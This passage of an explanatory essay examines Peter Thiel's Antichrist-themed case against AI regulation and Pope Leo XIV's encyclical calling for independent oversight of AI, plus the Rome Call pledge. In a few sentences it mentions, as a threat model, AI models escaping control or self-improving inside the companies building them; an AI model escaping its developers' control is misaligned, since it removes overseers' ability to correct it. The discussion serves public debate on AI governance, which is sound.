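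The ending of the story is also a problem for Thiel's argument. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) recounts how the Antichrist calls a council and offers each branch of Christianity what it has always wanted. Most of those present accept, but an old monk named John asks the Antichrist what he believes about Christ, and his silence reveals who he is. John's question is about faith, not policy. The Catholic Church's catechism, which The American Conservative quotes, likewise describes a deception that offers "an apparent solution to their problems at the price of apostasy from the truth". Apostasy means abandoning the faith. A treaty on AI might well be a false solution, but it would not require anyone to do that.

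Thiel places his hope in the katechon, the "restrainer" in 2 Thessalonians 2 that holds back the Antichrist until the appointed time. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what it is. Douglas Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that from the time of Constantine, Christians commonly linked it with government, through the rulers of Romans 13 who punish wrongdoers. Thiel thinks that anti-communism was the restrainer during the Cold War. He now considers the United States a natural candidate for both restrainer and Antichrist, because it leads both globalisation and the resistance to it.

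Thiel learned about the idea of the katechon from the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who had studied the German jurist Carl Schmitt. According to the magazine Arc, Schmitt feared the unification of the world, joined the Nazis and saw Hitler as the katechon, and Palaver was extremely critical of Schmitt. Schmitt's example shows that someone who believes his side is holding back the ultimate evil can excuse almost anything it does. Thiel came close to this in San Francisco when, according to the magazine Reason, he spoke well of an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

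Thiel knew René Girard, a literary scholar and religious thinker, at Stanford, and adopts his view that biblical prophecies of the apocalypse predict what human beings, not God, will do to humanity once people have powerful enough weapons. Girard also held that people want things because other people want them, which leads to rivalry. Thiel concludes that a society without economic growth will turn nasty, because people can gain only at each other's expense. Girard wrote that the Antichrist boasts of delivering the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised, so Thiel expects the Antichrist to look like "a great humanitarian", perhaps even "an effective altruist".

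### What the July essay says about the popes

The pope in the title of *The Pope and the Antichrist* is Benedict XVI, who resigned in 2013. Thiel and Wolfe argue that he believed he was living in the end times but said so plainly only in old age. In 2015, for example, he wrote to the Slovak politician Vladimír Palko that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". They ask whether Benedict suspected his successor, Francis, of being the Antichrist, a theory they call tempting but reject. Their own candidate is Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who had taught alongside Benedict and wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace.

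The essay does not name Pope Leo XIV or discuss AI regulation. It mentions artificial intelligence once, between climate change and demographic collapse in a list of dangers that young people fear. Anyone persuaded by the case against Küng might also distrust an interfaith pledge on AI, but Thiel and Wolfe do not draw that conclusion.

Some press accounts attribute claims to the essay that it does not make. Lichtenberg says it portrays a leader who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes" and cites AI to justify sweeping authority. This resembles Thiel's lectures and interviews but is not in the essay. Lichtenberg also cites "recent reporting" that Thiel has cast Leo's openness to AI regulation as unwitting service to the Antichrist. Earlier, *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, in the newsletter Letters from Leo, based a similar charge on a lecture. Reason found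 a narrower concern, not dependent on Leo's views on AI, in the San Francisco recordings. Thiel worried that Vice President Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would clash more often, because he fears a "caesaropapist fusion", in which one power controls both church and state.

Benedict is an awkward ally for Thiel because he called for a "true world political authority", as First Things' *The Pope and President Tangle* recalls. Thiel and Wolfe leave this out. Two replies to their essay differ on their reading of him. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that he had a lasting interest in the end of the world, while Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says that Thiel misunderstands him. Thiel's argument requires Benedict to have believed both that the Antichrist would come and that a world authority would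 be the Antichrist's government. Benedict could have believed the first without the second, so both replies may be right.

### The argument without the Antichrist

Thiel told Robinson that one can describe all of this in a "rationalist, non theological way". In secular terms, he argues that people underrate two risks. The first is a permanent global tyranny. People can flee a national dictatorship, and other countries can oppose it, but under a world government there would be nowhere to flee and no other country to oppose it. Thiel wants this risk listed alongside nuclear war and runaway AI. The second risk is stagnation. He thinks that progress outside computing has been disappointing since the 1960s, and that a society that stops growing is likely to become authoritarian.

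The risk of permanent tyranny belongs on the list, but how much it should count depends on how likely and how bad it is. If tyranny were as bad as human extinction, a treaty that cut the chance of extinction from 5 to 3 per cent would do more good than harm as long as it raised the chance of tyranny by less than two percentage points. If tyranny were only half as bad, the limit would be four points.

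Thiel offers no figures, and says such risks are hard to measure because there is only one world. He puts tyranny first because "no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to study a risk, but it doesn't make the risk larger. The risk of tyranny is also less neglected than he says, since Trump has rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI at the United Nations.

A race to build AI could also produce the tyranny that Thiel fears. If "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump says, the winner might be able to rule the world without any treaty. Thiel doubts that AI is that powerful. He has compared it in importance to the internet in the late 1990s, and said he was not sure it could end the stagnation. That estimate looks low after AI's recent results in mathematics. It also weakens his case for speed, because slowing a less important technology would do less harm. When an audience member asked about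 centralisation, Thiel replied that if AI were the only technology that mattered, a few players would probably control it, which he found "uncomfortably centralizing". His reasoning therefore implies that an unregulated race will become more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful.

Even if the secular argument can stand alone, Thiel brings in the Antichrist because he thinks the biblical framing makes people look for an alternative to both world government and destruction. *One World or None*, a 1946 American film about the atomic bomb, presented these as the only two options. Thiel says that people who hear the choice put that way will pick world government because nobody wants destruction. "Antichrist or Armageddon" describes the same options but makes both sound terrible. He says the biblical language "sounds crazier, but it's actually more hopeful". He concedes that his framing may be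 too dramatic, but thinks this is better than leaving the questions unasked.

Thiel may be right about the psychology, but people don't need the Bible to reject both options, because "tyranny or extinction" sounds just as bad. Kapoor and colleagues already offer a third way without mentioning scripture, which is to put resilience ahead of controlling the models. Thiel's own third way is vague. At the end of *Voyages to the End of the World*, the Christian answers "neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". In San Francisco, Thiel declined to give a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist. A reader who accepts his whole argument still won't know what to do about an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes control.

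### National rules, treaties and world government

Most AI rules are national or local, so steps 3 to 5 don't apply to them directly. California's SB 53, for example, gives nobody power over a company in France that does no business in California. Thiel replies that American regulators already govern the world in practice. He says other countries defer to the Food and Drug Administration on medicines, and nobody would trust Argentina's regulators to approve a new kind of nuclear reactor. He is right that one country's rules can have influence far beyond its borders, but other governments defer to the FDA by choice and can approve a drug it has rejected. This kind of world regulation is therefore not the inescapable tyranny described in step 4.

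Thiel's argument has more force against an international agreement to slow or stop AI, but enforcing one would not yet require monitoring "every keystroke". Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which inspectors can find much more easily than a programmer with a laptop. This may change, because as methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Enforcing a permanent ban would then mean watching more and more people. Thiel's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary pause or the testing of the largest models.

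Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them well, does not fully remove Thiel's worry either. Robinson cited the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who believes this principle could keep a very large government within Christian bounds. Thiel answered that if people treat climate change or nuclear weapons as absolute emergencies, all decisions will move to the top, and "the city of Palo Alto" will not have a say. The same would be true of AI if the danger is that one careless developer anywhere could harm everyone. That is a good reason to state in advance exactly which powers an international body would and would not have.

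The history of nuclear weapons is the best available test of whether controlling a dangerous technology leads to world government. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agreed in the 1940s that without world government there could be no permanent peace, and that without peace there would be atomic war. Eighty years later, there has been no world government and no nuclear war. Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while a few stayed out or left and built bombs. Thiel can answer that the world has been lucky, or that regulators held back nuclear power. But the treaty has not become a global state, and it looks very much like the third way he says people should seek.

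### Palantir and the charge of self-interest

The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance software. The company gives American intelligence agencies greater surveillance powers, and its contracts with the Trump administration have helped the administration deport people and collect sensitive data on all Americans, according to Contending Modernities' *A Tale of Two Cities*. Under Step 5, people are to blame for what they help to build, whatever they intend. By that standard, someone who builds surveillance tools serves the Antichrist at least as much as someone who drafts a treaty.

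Thiel partly concedes this. In lecture passages in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, he describes an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" and says that the technology industry's fortunes depend on it. He admits that companies such as PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted" but insists that they will never be simply in step with Washington, which Yudkowsky could also say of himself.

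In the same lecture Thiel complained that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money". Remarks like this invite the accusation that his theology protects his wealth. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", but accepts that Thiel may well be sincere. Self-interest helps explain why Thiel's examples of the Antichrist's servants include a climate activist and a philosopher but no surveillance company, though, as with Andreessen, it does not refute the argument.

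Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He admits that the subject sounds "wacky" but asks readers to "consider the source", an early backer of both Facebook and Donald Trump. That record might be a reason to listen to Thiel, but skill at picking companies and candidates has little to do with interpreting Paul's letters. The conservative site Hot Air offers a better defence in *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025), which treats the lectures as a warning against settling for a world government "in which risks aren't really allowed anymore". This reading keeps the part of the argument that people of any religion or none can judge.

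### The theologians' replies

Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised Pope Francis on AI, compared Thiel's plan for the Rome lectures to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). He also wrote an essay titled "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?" In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, Thiel mentions a priest, evidently Benanti, who asked that question without attending the talk. Thiel notes that the alleged heresy was political, "against the liberal consensus". That limited reply is fair, because someone can reject the liberal consensus and still be right about the Antichrist.

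Farrow's criticism is harder to answer because it comes from within the tradition that Thiel uses. He thinks "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is a false dilemma. In the Bible, the Antichrist both brings about Armageddon and meets his fate there, so the answer can only be "both". Thiel had told Robinson something similar, that the Antichrist comes first, the world state fails, and Armageddon follows anyway. Thiel could therefore reply that "neither" just means putting off both for as long as possible, which is what a restrainer does.

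Farrow also points out that Paul's restrainer holds back lawlessness. Thiel's Antichrist is nearly the opposite. *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, describes it as "an excess of law". The two pictures can be reconciled, since a tyrant can be lawless while issuing thousands of laws. But a Christian who wants to restrain lawlessness has as much reason to fear unaccountable companies as to fear regulators. Farrow says the lust for power is what needs restraining, and he doubts that technology entrepreneurs are equipped to restrain it.

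Lastly, Farrow asks why Thiel and Wolfe "show no interest in Jesus Christ", and argues that "deploying Christian symbols to express a thought does not make the thought Christian". Thiel told Robinson that he tries to go to church, but in San Francisco he said that "we don't need belief in God", only knowledge of God. Farrow's objection makes no difference to a secular reader, but it matters a great deal to a Christian, because Thiel claims the authority of scripture for his argument.

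### Whether any evidence could count against it

Thiel and Wolfe list people whom earlier Christians suspected of being the Antichrist, including Nero, Muhammad, Peter the Great, Napoleon and Franklin D. Roosevelt, but the world did not end under any of them. That record should make anyone cautious about naming new suspects, but Thiel's signs are so flexible that almost nothing could count against them. He treats the lack of discussion about the Antichrist as a possible sign that the Antichrist is coming. He also expects the Antichrist to seem humanitarian, so good intentions don't rule a suspect out. Thiel expects him to be young, because Christ and Alexander the Great both died at 33, but adds that in an ageing society perhaps "66 is the new 33". He also says that would-be Antichrists want a Nobel Peace Prize. Trump has campaigned for one, but Thiel's spokesman says that Thiel does not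 believe Trump is the Antichrist.

Inferring who serves the Antichrist from such signs is also logically flawed. *EA as Antichrist* summarises Thiel as saying that the Antichrist will try to slow AI in the name of peace and safety, that effective altruists want to do the same, and that they are therefore the Antichrist. By the same reasoning, firefighters are arsonists because both go to fires. Thiel's actual claim, that campaigners help the Antichrist unknowingly, avoids this mistake only if the rules they want would lead to a world tyranny. Lichtenberg objects that calling regulators legionnaires of the Antichrist closes the debate, because nobody would compromise with the Antichrist, even over the details of a safety test.

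The secular argument would gain support if governments kept emergency powers over AI after the emergency had passed, or if an international inspectorate began to control things unrelated to AI. If countries joined and left AI agreements freely, as they do with most treaties, that would be evidence against it. Thiel has suggested a safeguard for trade treaties that could also apply to AI. He said they "should always be negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade", because they will pay attention to the details. Negotiators who feared world government as much as he does would presumably demand that an AI treaty have a narrow scope, an expiry date and a right to withdraw.

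## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and the religious case for slowing and governing AI

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV quoted the fifth chapter of Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where Paul tells his readers not to sleep "as others do" but to keep awake. Leo takes keeping awake to mean putting AI under public control. Thiel supports nearly the opposite policy and uses the same chapter, taking the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from three verses earlier.

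Pope Leo XIV makes the case for slowing and governing AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and released ten days later. Leo argues that private companies have gained power over AI faster than governments can control it. He wants laws and independent overseers to restrain them, and politicians who can slow AI down. But he thinks that people who build technology can share in God's work of creation.

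### What an encyclical is, and the link to 1891

Popes used to address encyclicals to bishops, but since John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* (1963) they have often addressed them to everyone "of good will". An encyclical is one of the most authoritative documents a pope can issue, though popes very rarely use one to define infallible doctrine. The Second Vatican Council, which met in the 1960s, asked Catholics to give even ordinary papal teaching a "religious submission of mind and will".

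That duty is strongest for moral principles and weaker for a pope's practical judgements about how to apply them. A faithful Catholic might accept that no machine should decide to kill someone, yet doubt that outside auditors would notice a dangerous model. At the launch, Leo XIV (2026) said in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* that the Church does "not possess technical answers" and does not want to displace those with expertise.

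Leo signed the letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers. He had chosen his name with that document in mind. Kim Daniels told KQED that two days after his election, Leo said he was called to respond to the digital revolution. He now thinks AI may have greater consequences than factories did.

*Rerum Novarum* accepted industry and defended private property against the socialists. But Leo XIII denied that a wage is fair merely because a worker has agreed to it, since a hungry person will agree to almost anything. The same reasoning applies to a job applicant who "consents" to screening by an algorithm because every employer uses one. This argument is based on rights and consent and doesn't depend on any religious premise.

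Later popes developed *Rerum Novarum* into Catholic social doctrine, the Church's body of teaching on society, work and politics. In the transcript in Rev's *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, a speaker at the launch summarised the doctrine as holding that social order rests on human dignity, that the earth's resources are for everyone, and that power must be accountable and "exercised at multiple social levels". The speaker added that these principles apply inside the Church too.

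One of the doctrine's main ideas is the common good, the social conditions that let all people and groups flourish. If AI made nine people in ten much richer but left the tenth with no work and no say, total wealth might rise, but the common good would suffer. Leo, quoting Paul VI, says true development concerns "each man and the whole man". He therefore can't decide how fast AI should advance by comparing expected deaths, as Bostrom does, although his concern for each person must include the patients whom a delay would harm.

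### Machines as tools

The Vatican had already set out its view of what AI is in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, relationships and a desire for truth, while AI performs tasks. AI is therefore a product of human intelligence rather than another form of it, and people remain responsible for what it does.

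This distinction doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. The mathematical proofs AI has produced over the past year don't refute it, because proving a theorem is also a task. For the same reason, no experiment could confirm it.

In October 2026, Leo told a group of scientists that "machines are tools, not persons" and warned that legal personhood for AI would leave victims facing "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Companies already have legal personhood, but their victims can sue them because companies have money. If an AI system had legal personhood but no assets, its maker could easily shift blame onto it. Leo's warning is sound for that case, and would be even if he were wrong about machines and some AI systems turned out to have experiences of their own.

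### Babel and Jerusalem

In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis 11, people who share a single language build a tower to make a name for themselves, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, an official at the Persian court returns to ruined Jerusalem and persuades its discouraged people to rebuild the walls, with each group repairing its own section.

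The builders of Babel wanted glory and uniformity, while Nehemiah's people kept their differences and worked for a city they would share. Both projects involved ambitious construction, so the contrast is not between technology and simplicity. At the launch, Leo compared Nehemiah's rebuilding to his experience of the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he was working at the time. He said he learned then that rebuilding also means "repairing bonds" and that nobody does it alone. He added that the walls in Nehemiah's story do not justify shutting people out.

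Opponents of global regulation can also cite Babel. In the story, all of humanity unites behind one plan, and God stops the project by dividing them. A reader who shares Thiel's fears could take this as a judgment against world government. Leo's reading applies to a company that wants to build one superhuman system for everybody, but his objection to uniformity would apply equally to a world regulator that imposed a single design.

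The story of Nehemiah also gives only partial support to the case for slowing AI. His people finished the wall in 52 days because hostile neighbours were threatening to attack, and half of his men stood guard with spears while the others built. An American accelerationist who is worried about China could cite this as strong support for building quickly. The two stories clearly illustrate what Leo values in a builder, but they don't settle how fast AI should be built.

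### The argument about power

Leo's argument for regulation has roughly this structure:

1. Every person has a dignity that does not depend on intelligence or productivity. (Moral)
2. Technology is never neutral (paragraphs 9 and 104). (Factual)
3. Private power over technology has outrun the power of states (paragraphs 5 and 95). (Factual)
4. Nobody should have great power over other people without answering to them. (Moral)
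5. Aligning AI is not enough if a few people decide its morality (paragraph 107). (Moral)
6. Therefore AI needs legal frameworks and independent oversight (paragraph 106), and politicians who are able to slow things down (paragraph 107).

Leo bases the first premise on his belief that God gives each person a vocation that "no machine can replace or block". Many atheists accept the same premise for other reasons, and the fourth is common in democratic politics, so a secular reader can follow the whole argument.

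The second premise sounds stronger than it needs to be. A kitchen knife is politically neutral, and people usually blame whoever misuses one. But the designers of an algorithm that ranks patients or job applicants have to decide what counts as success and which records to train it on. Leo mentions algorithms that block people's access to healthcare and employment because the algorithms' data are "tainted by prejudice and injustice". Such design choices affect other people, so it is reasonable to place duties on the designers as well as the users.

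The third premise is more accurate for some countries than for others. A small state has almost no influence over a frontier developer in California, but the United States has a great deal, and the Trump administration was restricting frontier models within weeks of the encyclical's release. American companies are powerful partly because Congress has not passed a law to govern them, which it could still do.

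Leo's fifth point is his most original. It concerns alignment, the technical work of making AI systems act on the intentions or values that people give them. Leo points out that successful alignment would also increase the power of whoever chose the values, because a perfectly obedient system does exactly what its owners want. Most discussion of AI risk treats successful alignment as the solution. Leo's criticism applies to Anthropic, which writes the principles that it trains its own models to follow and whose co-founder spoke at the encyclical's launch.

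Somebody has to choose the values, and a government might choose worse ones than a company would. In a dictatorship, public control of AI would give the dictator another tool. Leo's conclusion follows only if the overseers answer to the public, which is why he asks for independent oversight.

That word also separates his position from the White House's. Under the companies' accord with the administration, each developer hires its own auditor. The encyclical also goes further than the Rome Call, a voluntary pledge on AI ethics that the Vatican launched in 2020. PBS News summed up the encyclical as a call for "robust regulation", which Trump, in one version of his November speech, said the United States opposes.

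### What "disarming" AI means

In paragraph 110, Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed". At the launch he admitted that the word is strong and said he chose it to attract attention. He meant that people should free AI from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, and said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

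The nuclear comparison is helpful in one way, because it shows that people can oppose some uses of AI without opposing all of them, just as they can oppose warheads without opposing power stations. But inspectors can tell a warhead from a power station, whereas the same AI model can help one person repair software and another attack it. Since nobody can disarm such a model by removing a part, disarming AI has to mean restricting what people do with it, or withholding a model when its dangerous uses can't be prevented.

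Leo is most specific about war. On 30 October 2026 he encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Silverman (2026) in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had made a similar appeal in August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

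Leo insists that human oversight of such decisions be "effective, informed, and responsible". An officer who approves a list of several hundred targets in an hour, with no time to check any of them, is technically overseeing the machine, but by Leo's standard has already delegated the decision.

Leo's programme includes building as well as disarming. In paragraph 111 he describes building as a share in creation. He had already called human beings "co-workers in the work of creation" at a conference in December 2025, where he also said that AI must not merely concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, according to Brookings. At the launch he told the audience not to fear AI. Andreessen also treats building as almost sacred, but he expects technology to save people, while the speaker in Rev's transcript listed AI with the market and the nation state among the false idols that popes have warned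 against.

### Whether Leo has asked for a pause

Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, writes that Leo was talking about one long before the alarm of September 2026, when Amodei and others called for a slowdown. That is misleading if "pause" means a temporary stop to frontier development. His main statements on the subject ask for other things:

| Date | What Leo said | What would slow down or stop |
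|---|---|---|
| May 2026, paragraph 106 | AI may need a slower pace of adoption | The use of AI by employers, schools, hospitals and others |
| May 2026, paragraph 107 | Politics must be able to slow things down | Whatever politicians decide, which could include development |
| 28 September 2026 | Experts' concerns about AI are serious | Nothing specific |
| 30 October 2026 | People must sometimes reject applications of AI | Particular harmful uses |
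| 30 October 2026 | States should move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons | One class of weapon |

Slowing the adoption of AI need not slow its development. A hospital can wait two years before using a new model while the developer trains three more. Slower adoption gives workers time to retrain and schools time to adjust, but it does nothing to prevent recursive self-improvement or a model escaping control inside the company building it, since both can happen before the model has any customers.

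Paragraph 107 is therefore more important for the worst risks. Leo's position there resembles that of *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees asked for the means to slow development, not a slowdown itself.

His later remarks show that he takes those risks seriously. On the flight home from France in September, he told reporters that he was not in "panic mode" but that the experts' warnings were not "fake news". According to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), he wanted to keep AI from ever becoming able to destroy humanity and was "relatively optimistic" about the chances of doing so. The two Catholic AI experts in Gina Christian's *Experts* (2026) went a little further that month, saying that the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

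Leo did not include a pause in AI development among the five considerations he offered scientists at the meeting on 30 October, although it would have been a natural occasion to ask for one. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a well-known 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Leo's considerations were that AI's future is not predetermined, machines are tools, people must never delegate certain decisions, AI must serve the common good, and the world needs institutions to put these principles into practice.

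Leo said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, also quotes his warning that people who see AI as a race risk "forgetting those who are left behind". A regulator who took these remarks literally would refuse to allow the release of an uncontrollable model, however useful it was. Mandatory testing, with the power to block a release, would fit this position. The same reasoning could also justify a pause if every new frontier model were uncontrollable, but Leo has not claimed that they are.

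### How the same doctrine limits regulators

Catholic social doctrine both justifies regulation and limits it. Leo XIII wrote in *Rerum Novarum* that the law must not go further "than is required for the remedy of the evil". In 1931 Pius XI developed this into the principle of subsidiarity and called it an injustice for a higher body to take over what a smaller one can do for itself.

Under subsidiarity, different authorities decide different questions about AI. Parents and teachers can decide whether a class should use a chatbot, because they know the children and will see the results. Testing whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and access to the model, so it is a job for a national government or a body with similar resources. No single country can settle the rules for autonomous weapons, because a country that gives them up will want to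 know that its enemies have done the same.

A regulator who accepted the principle would have to show that each of its powers does something smaller bodies can't. A licence for every use of AI would fail this test, and so would a rule that made a small company with a chatbot about Church teaching file the same safety reports as a frontier developer. California's SB 53 does better, since its heaviest duties apply only to the largest frontier developers.

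Leo's warning against uniformity adds a second limit. If a few executives shouldn't decide the morality of everyone's AI, neither should a few officials. A government can forbid a model to help with mass murder without prescribing how it should answer questions about religion or marriage. Leo's position is surprisingly close to the best argument in the e/acc *Notes*, that a society learns from variety and uniform rules destroy that variety. Unlike e/acc, he thinks a few dominant companies could destroy it too.

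All this is in some tension with Leo's wish for global bodies. In October he called finding suitable international institutions the "most urgent" challenge, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Subsidiarity permits such institutions for dangers that cross borders, but people can describe almost any problem as global. Thiel's worry about this is reasonable and a good argument for giving an international AI body a short list of tasks.

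### Rivals and "political realism"

The most common objection to any slowdown is that rivals would ignore it. Matthew Sanders, who runs Longbeard, a company that builds AI products for the Catholic Church, raised this objection with Religion News Service in 2025, before the encyclical. He said a pope who called for a halt would be "wasting his time" because AI is "a geopolitical issue" between the United States and China. He thought people needed leadership from the pope, not fear.

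Leo addresses rivalry between states in chapter five. He criticises "political realism", the view that states have to pursue power because no higher authority will protect them, and that moral appeals make little difference. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is a short version of this view. Leo instead defends multilateralism, in which many states cooperate through shared rules and institutions.

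Part of Leo's case is strong. Realism can make itself true, because a country that expects its rival to race will race as well, and the rival will then see its own suspicions confirmed. But whether diplomacy can break the circle depends on what the two countries want. Suppose both would rather slow down together than race each other. There are then two possibilities:

- Each country would like best of all to race while the other slows down. Promises are then worth little, and an agreement needs inspections and penalties.
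- Each country thinks that even a lone racer would probably lose control of its AI and suffer with everyone else. Neither then has a reason to cheat, and each mainly needs assurance that the other sees the danger too.

Leo's appeals to conscience could help in the second situation by spreading a shared understanding of the risk, but they would achieve little by themselves in the first. He seems to recognise this when he asks for "effective" institutions. He has much less influence in China, where Catholics are a tiny minority, than in the United States, so his preaching might slow American AI development more than Chinese.

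Sanders's objection counts only against an appeal for a general halt, which Leo has not made. Independent oversight of American companies doesn't require China's agreement, unless the oversight is so slow that the companies lose their lead.

### Too vague, too cautious or too timid

The encyclical gives little technical help to a legislator who wants to turn it into law. "Independent oversight" does not specify which models an overseer should test, what result would count as a failure, or who pays. Supporters of SB 53 and of a far stricter licensing system could both quote paragraph 106.

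*Rerum Novarum* was just as general. Leo XIII wrote that wages should be enough to support a thrifty worker but named no figure. Others worked out the details, among them John A. Ryan, an American priest who published *A Living Wage* in 1906 and campaigned for the minimum-wage law that Minnesota passed in 1913. This precedent is encouraging, but the law came 22 years after the encyclical, and AI companies expect to automate much of their own research in far less time.

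The principles rule out some things, such as a weapon that chooses its own human targets or a system in which companies answer only to themselves.

A more troubling objection is that Leo neglects the poor, who have gained most from growth. More than a billion people have escaped extreme poverty since 1990, largely because their countries became more productive. If AI can continue this, slower adoption will mean some lost lives in poor countries, but only some lost convenience in rich ones. Leo partly answers this by asking that AI serve "richer countries and poorer ones" alike, since growth does not reach everyone automatically. But a village clinic with no doctor has more to gain from a good diagnostic system than a hospital in Boston, and less to lose if the system is imperfect, so concern for each person would favour faster adoption there. The case for a slower pace is stronger for uses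 that threaten people's jobs or freedom than for AI in general.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, thinks the encyclical should have gone further. His book with Simon Johnson, *Power and Progress* (2023), suggests one way to do so. They argue that new machines have enriched ordinary people only when workers and voters were strong enough to demand a share, and that societies can choose between technology that replaces workers and technology that makes them more useful. Leo agrees that the future of AI "is not pre-determined". Because oversight alone would not change what companies have an incentive to build, someone persuaded by the book would also want reforms such as ending tax rules that make a machine cheaper than an employee.

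### Olah, the Jesuits and Congress

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch, and Leo thanked him by name and accepted his "invitation to walk together". Fortune (2026) reports that the Vatican included Anthropic as part of a decade-long effort to talk to Silicon Valley about AI's harm to people. Whatever the Vatican intended, including the company was bound to look political, because Anthropic was then fighting the Trump administration in court over access to its technology.

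Olah, who helps to run a frontier AI company, told the audience that AI might replace human labour "at a very large scale", and that developers need outside critics and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". If commercial pressure can distort the judgement of well-meaning developers, their promises are not a sufficient safeguard. But a company that welcomes criticism can still ignore it, and a pope has no power to stop a release. Governments do have that power, and Olah also included them in his list of outsiders who should be involved.

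American Jesuits made the Catholic case in a letter to Congress in June 2026. In August Leo himself told the International Catholic Legislators Network that AI and human dignity were "one of the defining questions of our age" (Leo XIV, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). He has also gained allies who don't share his theology. After the October meeting, the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, praised the Vatican's moral leadership (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*). Marcus, who was also there, considers Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders".

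The encyclical has drawn admiration, but there is less evidence that it has changed votes. Brookings thought it unclear how much Leo's statements would affect governments or businesses, although the world's 1.4 billion Catholics give him an audience that no other leader has. Vice President Vance is Catholic, but the administration he serves in still relies on AI companies' promises.

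## Voluntary AI pledges signed by leaders of many religions

The Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics is six years older than Leo's encyclical. According to Rome Call's *The call*, the first signers, on 28 February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life (a Vatican body concerned with the ethics of medicine and technology), Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders have signed since. The pledge is voluntary, so it matters only if it changes how signers behave or helps governments pass binding rules later.

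### What signers promise and who checks

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) contains six principles. All of them leave a good deal open:

| Principle | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | How full the explanation must be, and who receives it |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit | Who pays for access |
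| Responsibility | People who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Who compensates the victim of a mistake |
| Impartiality | Nobody should create bias or act on it | Which measure of fairness applies |
| Reliability | AI systems must work reliably | How often a system may fail |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | Which data a company may collect |

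None of the six covers how fast AI should be developed or when a company should withhold a dangerous model, so a developer could honour them all and still race its competitors.

The signers also agreed that it was essential "to consider" a "duty of explanation", but they did not commit to one. Under such a duty, people could learn the logic and purpose of an algorithm that affects them. RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) illustrates the need for it with the example of a public-health system whose decisions nobody could appeal.

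It is unclear how firmly the Rome Call's signers are committed to its principles. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote them, whereas the Rome Call's website describes signers as committed to "follow and comply". A company accused of breaking its word could cite the weaker 2020 wording.

To join, an organisation must make concrete commitments, promote the principles, report what it has done and publicise the Call, according to Rome Call's *Join Us*. Its policies must not conflict with the principles. In return, it joins a network of like-minded organisations and is mentioned on the website. The conditions don't provide for inspections, deadlines or penalties, so each organisation in effect reports on itself. By contrast, under SB 53, California can fine a company that ignores its own safety plan.

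### From Rome to Hiroshima

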